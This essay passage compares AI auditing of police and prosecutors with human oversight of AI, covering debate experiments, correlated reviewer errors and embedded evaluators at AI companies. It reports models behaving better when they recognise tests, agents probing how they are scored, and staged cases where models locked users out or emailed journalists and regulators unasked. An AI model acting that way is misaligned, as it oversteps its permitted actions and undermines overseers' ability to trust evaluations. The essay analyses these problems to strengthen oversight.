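*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) measured judges' accuracy before and after they followed a debate, in an experiment designed so that they could not already know the answers. It also counted how often a debate corrected a wrong belief and how often it led a judge to abandon a correct one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%, a statistically significant gain. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. The paper describes this as the benefit carrying over,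 but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of a real improvement. Weaker AI models did better in some settings and worse in others.

Even the significant result is modest. If the judges were choosing between two answers, guessing would have been wrong in five cases out of ten, and they were still wrong in four. A court could not rely on a method that errs that often.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about weak AI judges. It compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and with showing the judge only the answer. The judge scored a stronger model's answers for use in training, so the two papers' conclusions may differ partly because their judges had different tasks.

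The gap in ability between supervisor and supervised also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often a weaker model would successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with that advantage should score about ten points in every eleven games. The estimated success rates for oversight were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the bluffing game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fell further as the supervised model became stronger.

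### The two directions compared

An AI that audits officials faces a different mix of difficulties from people who supervise an AI.

| | An AI audits officials | People oversee an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | Mostly the officials, though cameras and laboratories produce some of it | Mostly the developer's logging software, though the AI writes its own explanations |
| Who knows more | Officials know what happened off the record, but the AI may have read more of the file than anyone | The AI may know more about the task, but people know more about what they wanted |
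| Can the auditor rerun the conduct? | No | Yes, often thousands of times |
| Can the auditor plant test cases? | Seldom, because staging a crime or a false witness can harm real people | Yes, but the AI may recognise a test |
| What rights does the audited party have? | Lawyers, unions, hearings and appeals | The AI has no legal right to a hearing, but its developer can protect trade secrets |

Auditors of AI models have a big advantage over auditors of police because they can test earlier versions of a model, but nobody can go back and test a detective who bullied a witness in 1993. OpenAI has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine saved versions of a model from its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can compare earlier and later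 versions to find out when a bad behavior appeared.

One weakness of AI tests is that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had tried to learn how their work would be scored. Officials adapt to audits too, but an officer on patrol usually can't tell which recording a supervisor will watch.

Officials' right to contest findings makes audits slower but more accurate. An officer can explain, for example, that a suspect was reaching for something outside the camera's view. Nobody appeals on behalf of a model that fails a badly designed test, so developers need to look for flaws in their tests themselves.

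### Does access matter more than intelligence?

The exonerations suggest that an auditor's access to evidence may matter more than its intelligence. Anyone could have understood the blood test that cleared John Thompson of a carjacking, but it wasn't in the defence's papers, so even a far more capable AI could not have found it there.

Oversight experiments offer some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they could not read, with help from people who could. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors with consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The experts had an advantage over the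 judges because they could read the story, not because they were more intelligent.

A recent dispute about AI companies was also about access. In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a figure above two was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

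METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have done METR's calculation, no matter how skilled they were.

But exonerations are a biased sample for this argument, because each one required somebody to find evidence and persuade an official body that it mattered. If a lawyer had the decisive document but failed to understand it, the conviction would probably still stand and would not appear in the data. Exoneration data therefore includes many cases where lawyers lacked access to the evidence, but very few where they had it and didn't understand it.

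Access to the record also helps a supervisor much less if they cannot interpret it. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When there was no hidden text, as in mathematics questions, the results were mixed. METR had a similar difficulty at Anthropic. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what to conclude from it.

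A capable AI might make this worse by keeping a complete record full of misleading explanations. The argument that auditors need access more than intelligence is strongest when an ordinary reader would recognise the breach on sight, as with Thompson's blood test. A supervisor of advanced AI also needs the full record, but may still have to work out which of its explanations are misleading.

### When people grade the AI that grades people

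If people decide whether an AI auditor is right, the auditor can repeat their mistakes. New York's police supervisors, for example, approved 99% of stops in a period when the court monitor found many unlawful ones. If a developer treated the supervisors' decisions as the correct answers, a program that approved every stop would score 99% and find no unlawful stops. If the same supervisors then checked its work, they would find little to correct.

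Having a person double-check the AI seems like an obvious remedy. Its value depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share p of all breaches, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, with 0 meaning that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each misses 20% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss

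0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

The person now misses 60% of the breaches that the AI missed, up from 20%. As a result, three times as many breaches go undetected, even though neither reviewer has become less accurate overall.

The shared errors are also hard to notice. An office might estimate the total number of breaches by comparing the person's findings with the AI's, as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the person finds 80% of the breaches that the AI found, the office assumes that the person finds 80% of all breaches. The table shows what happens with 1,000 breaches.

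| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that both find | 640 | 720 |
| Breaches that at least one finds | 960 | 880 |
| Breaches that both miss | 40 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 800 × 800 / 640 = 1,000 | 800 × 800 / 720 ≈ 889 |
| Estimated number that both miss | 40 | 9 |

If the reviewers' errors were correlated, the office would believe it had missed only nine breaches, when the real number was 120. Reviewers that are more alike agree more often, which makes the audit look better.

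Using a second AI instead of a person does not necessarily help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

People can also adopt an AI's errors if they see its answer first. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Reviewers of body-camera footage should therefore record their own judgment before they see whether the software flagged the video.

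Some checks do not depend on anyone's opinion. A DNA test can contradict both the jury and the AI, and a document planted to test the AI has a known answer. But no laboratory test can establish whether a man on the street freely agreed to a search. For questions like that, an office could have a defence lawyer, a retired judge and a police trainer label the same recordings separately. They would make different mistakes, and the recordings they disagreed about would be the ones to examine most carefully.

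### AI companies as the audited party

Employees of AI companies also have rules to follow, including their employers' published safety policies. Much of the evidence about whether they comply is in internal messages, test results and incident reports, which the company controls just as a police department controls its files. An auditor could, for example, compare the date of a required safety test with the date staff first used a new model to check whether the test came first.

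Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, partly to verify that the companies kept their safety commitments. METR had already tried a smaller version. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The report assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, not just product safety.

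Earlier outside tests mostly covered models shortly before release, though OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents from earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't learn about from the model alone.

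Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR this kind of access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two assessors at OpenAI. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

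| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, with more if OpenAI agrees |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
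| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

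Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, confidential communications with lawyers and details of how it builds its models, according to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian report on the announcement. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

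OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access does not amount to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

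The restriction on conversations is probably the more serious one. Some police misconduct leaves no trace except in a witness's memory, and an employee may be the only person who can report that a manager quietly skipped a safety test. That employee is unlikely to come forward if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. As with an English schedule of unused material, readers of the table can't see the withheld items but know that something is missing. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that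 year, METR (2026) also read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but much less for a finding that staff broke the company's own rules, because the company cannot undo the breach.

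None of these evaluators can force a company to let them stay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

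The criticism of METR's authority is right, but "no meaningful check" is too strong, because METR published an unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold. The factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and audits there became more honest after outsiders began choosing and paying the auditors. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

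Using an AI auditor at these companies would create another conflict of interest. Six people cannot read years of internal messages, so they would want a strong model to help, and the strongest available may be one that the audited company trained. Evaluators could reduce the risk of bias by running the same search with a competitor's model and comparing the results, though the two models might share blind spots.

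### Reports that nobody asked for

Someone with authority commissioned each audit described so far, choosing the rule, opening the records and deciding who would receive the findings. A model that reports suspected wrongdoing unasked, while doing another job, makes all three decisions itself.

Anthropic described this behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. In some tests, researchers invented serious wrongdoing by the model's users, gave the model command-line access and told it to take initiative. The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, while working for a drug company, it found signs of fraud in a clinical trial and wrote to federal regulators. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading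 information.

In October 2025, Anthropic used an automated testing tool called Petri on 14 leading models from several companies. Some tried to report their employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. The scenarios were staged, so they can't show how often models report real people. But a reporting system that depends so heavily on how its instructions are worded is a poor substitute for an audit.

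The problem is worse when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose an agent carries out a million office tasks, 100 of which involve serious fraud. It reports 90 of the 100 and wrongly reports 0.1% of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false reports, so only 8% of its reports are correct. Each false report might accuse a named person to the police.

An agent doing another job also tends to see only part of the record. An agent transcribing the detective's notebook in the pharmacy case could notice that Hale's doubts would help Moss. But it could not tell whether the defence already had page 44, because it would not have the receipt, which an auditor would have along with the notebook.

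Still, unsolicited reports can expose wrongdoing that nobody wants to audit. Much of the law protecting human whistleblowers exists for this reason. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the observation that many environmental crimes are hard to detect without knowledgeable insiders. It also describes legal scholar Orly Lobel's model, in which employees should normally report inside the organisation first and can reasonably report outside it if it does not respond.

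A police department or prosecutor's office could adapt this for AI by deciding in advance where a model may send a concern. The recipient should sometimes be outside the organization. In John Thompson's case, prosecutors already had the blood test, so an internal report could have gone to the people who were hiding it. A named inspector or judge would be a better choice. The model could then report a concern without choosing an outside recipient, such as a journalist, on its own.

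### Whether an AI auditor should be able to act

An AI auditor could also have its own powers, such as blocking the deletion of a recording, sending a document to the defence or suspending an officer's access to a database. The best argument for this is that people often ignore what audits find. Supervisors in Vallejo left flagged recordings unreviewed, and New York's police department rarely disciplines officers for improper stops. An automatic consequence would not depend on a sergeant's willingness to confront a colleague, and it could come before a department deletes the recording.

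However, giving an AI authority would let its errors cause harm directly. In the earlier example of a file with 10,000 undisclosed documents, the auditor raised about 235 flags, of which 36 were correct. If it could only stop people deleting the flagged documents, the 199 mistakes would do almost no harm. If it could send all 235 documents to the defence, most of the mistakes would still be harmless, but one might reveal an informant's name. If each flag led to a penalty, 199 penalties would be unjustified. A fault in the software could also affect every office that used it, whereas a bad supervisor affects one team.

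Officials have a right to know the case against them and to answer it, and an instant penalty would deny them that right. Harsher automatic penalties would also give them more reason to keep their conduct out of the records.

The supervisors and prosecutors whose work an AI auditor checks are among the people best placed to correct it. If the auditor can punish them, they may hesitate to report its mistakes or reduce its powers. The auditor's authority could therefore make its serious faults harder to fix, which is a further danger for scalable oversight.

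Some researchers study how an AI should decide between acting and asking for permission. *The Oversight Game* treats this as a game in which the AI and the person each choose how much control the person exercises. It proves that, under certain conditions, reducing oversight is compatible with safety. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method, with formal guarantees, for making an AI agent more cautious while it works. Methods of this kind have to learn from somebody's judgment of which actions were harmful, so they would learn very little from a police department that judged almost every stop to be proper.

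An AI auditor could safely begin with powers that a person can easily reverse. It could preserve any recording or document that it flags, and send the flag to a judge or inspector as well as to the office concerned. A prosecutor who thought a record was being held by mistake could ask the judge the next day to lift the hold. A person who had looked at the evidence and heard from the official would still have to decide on any punishment, and on any disclosure that might endanger someone.
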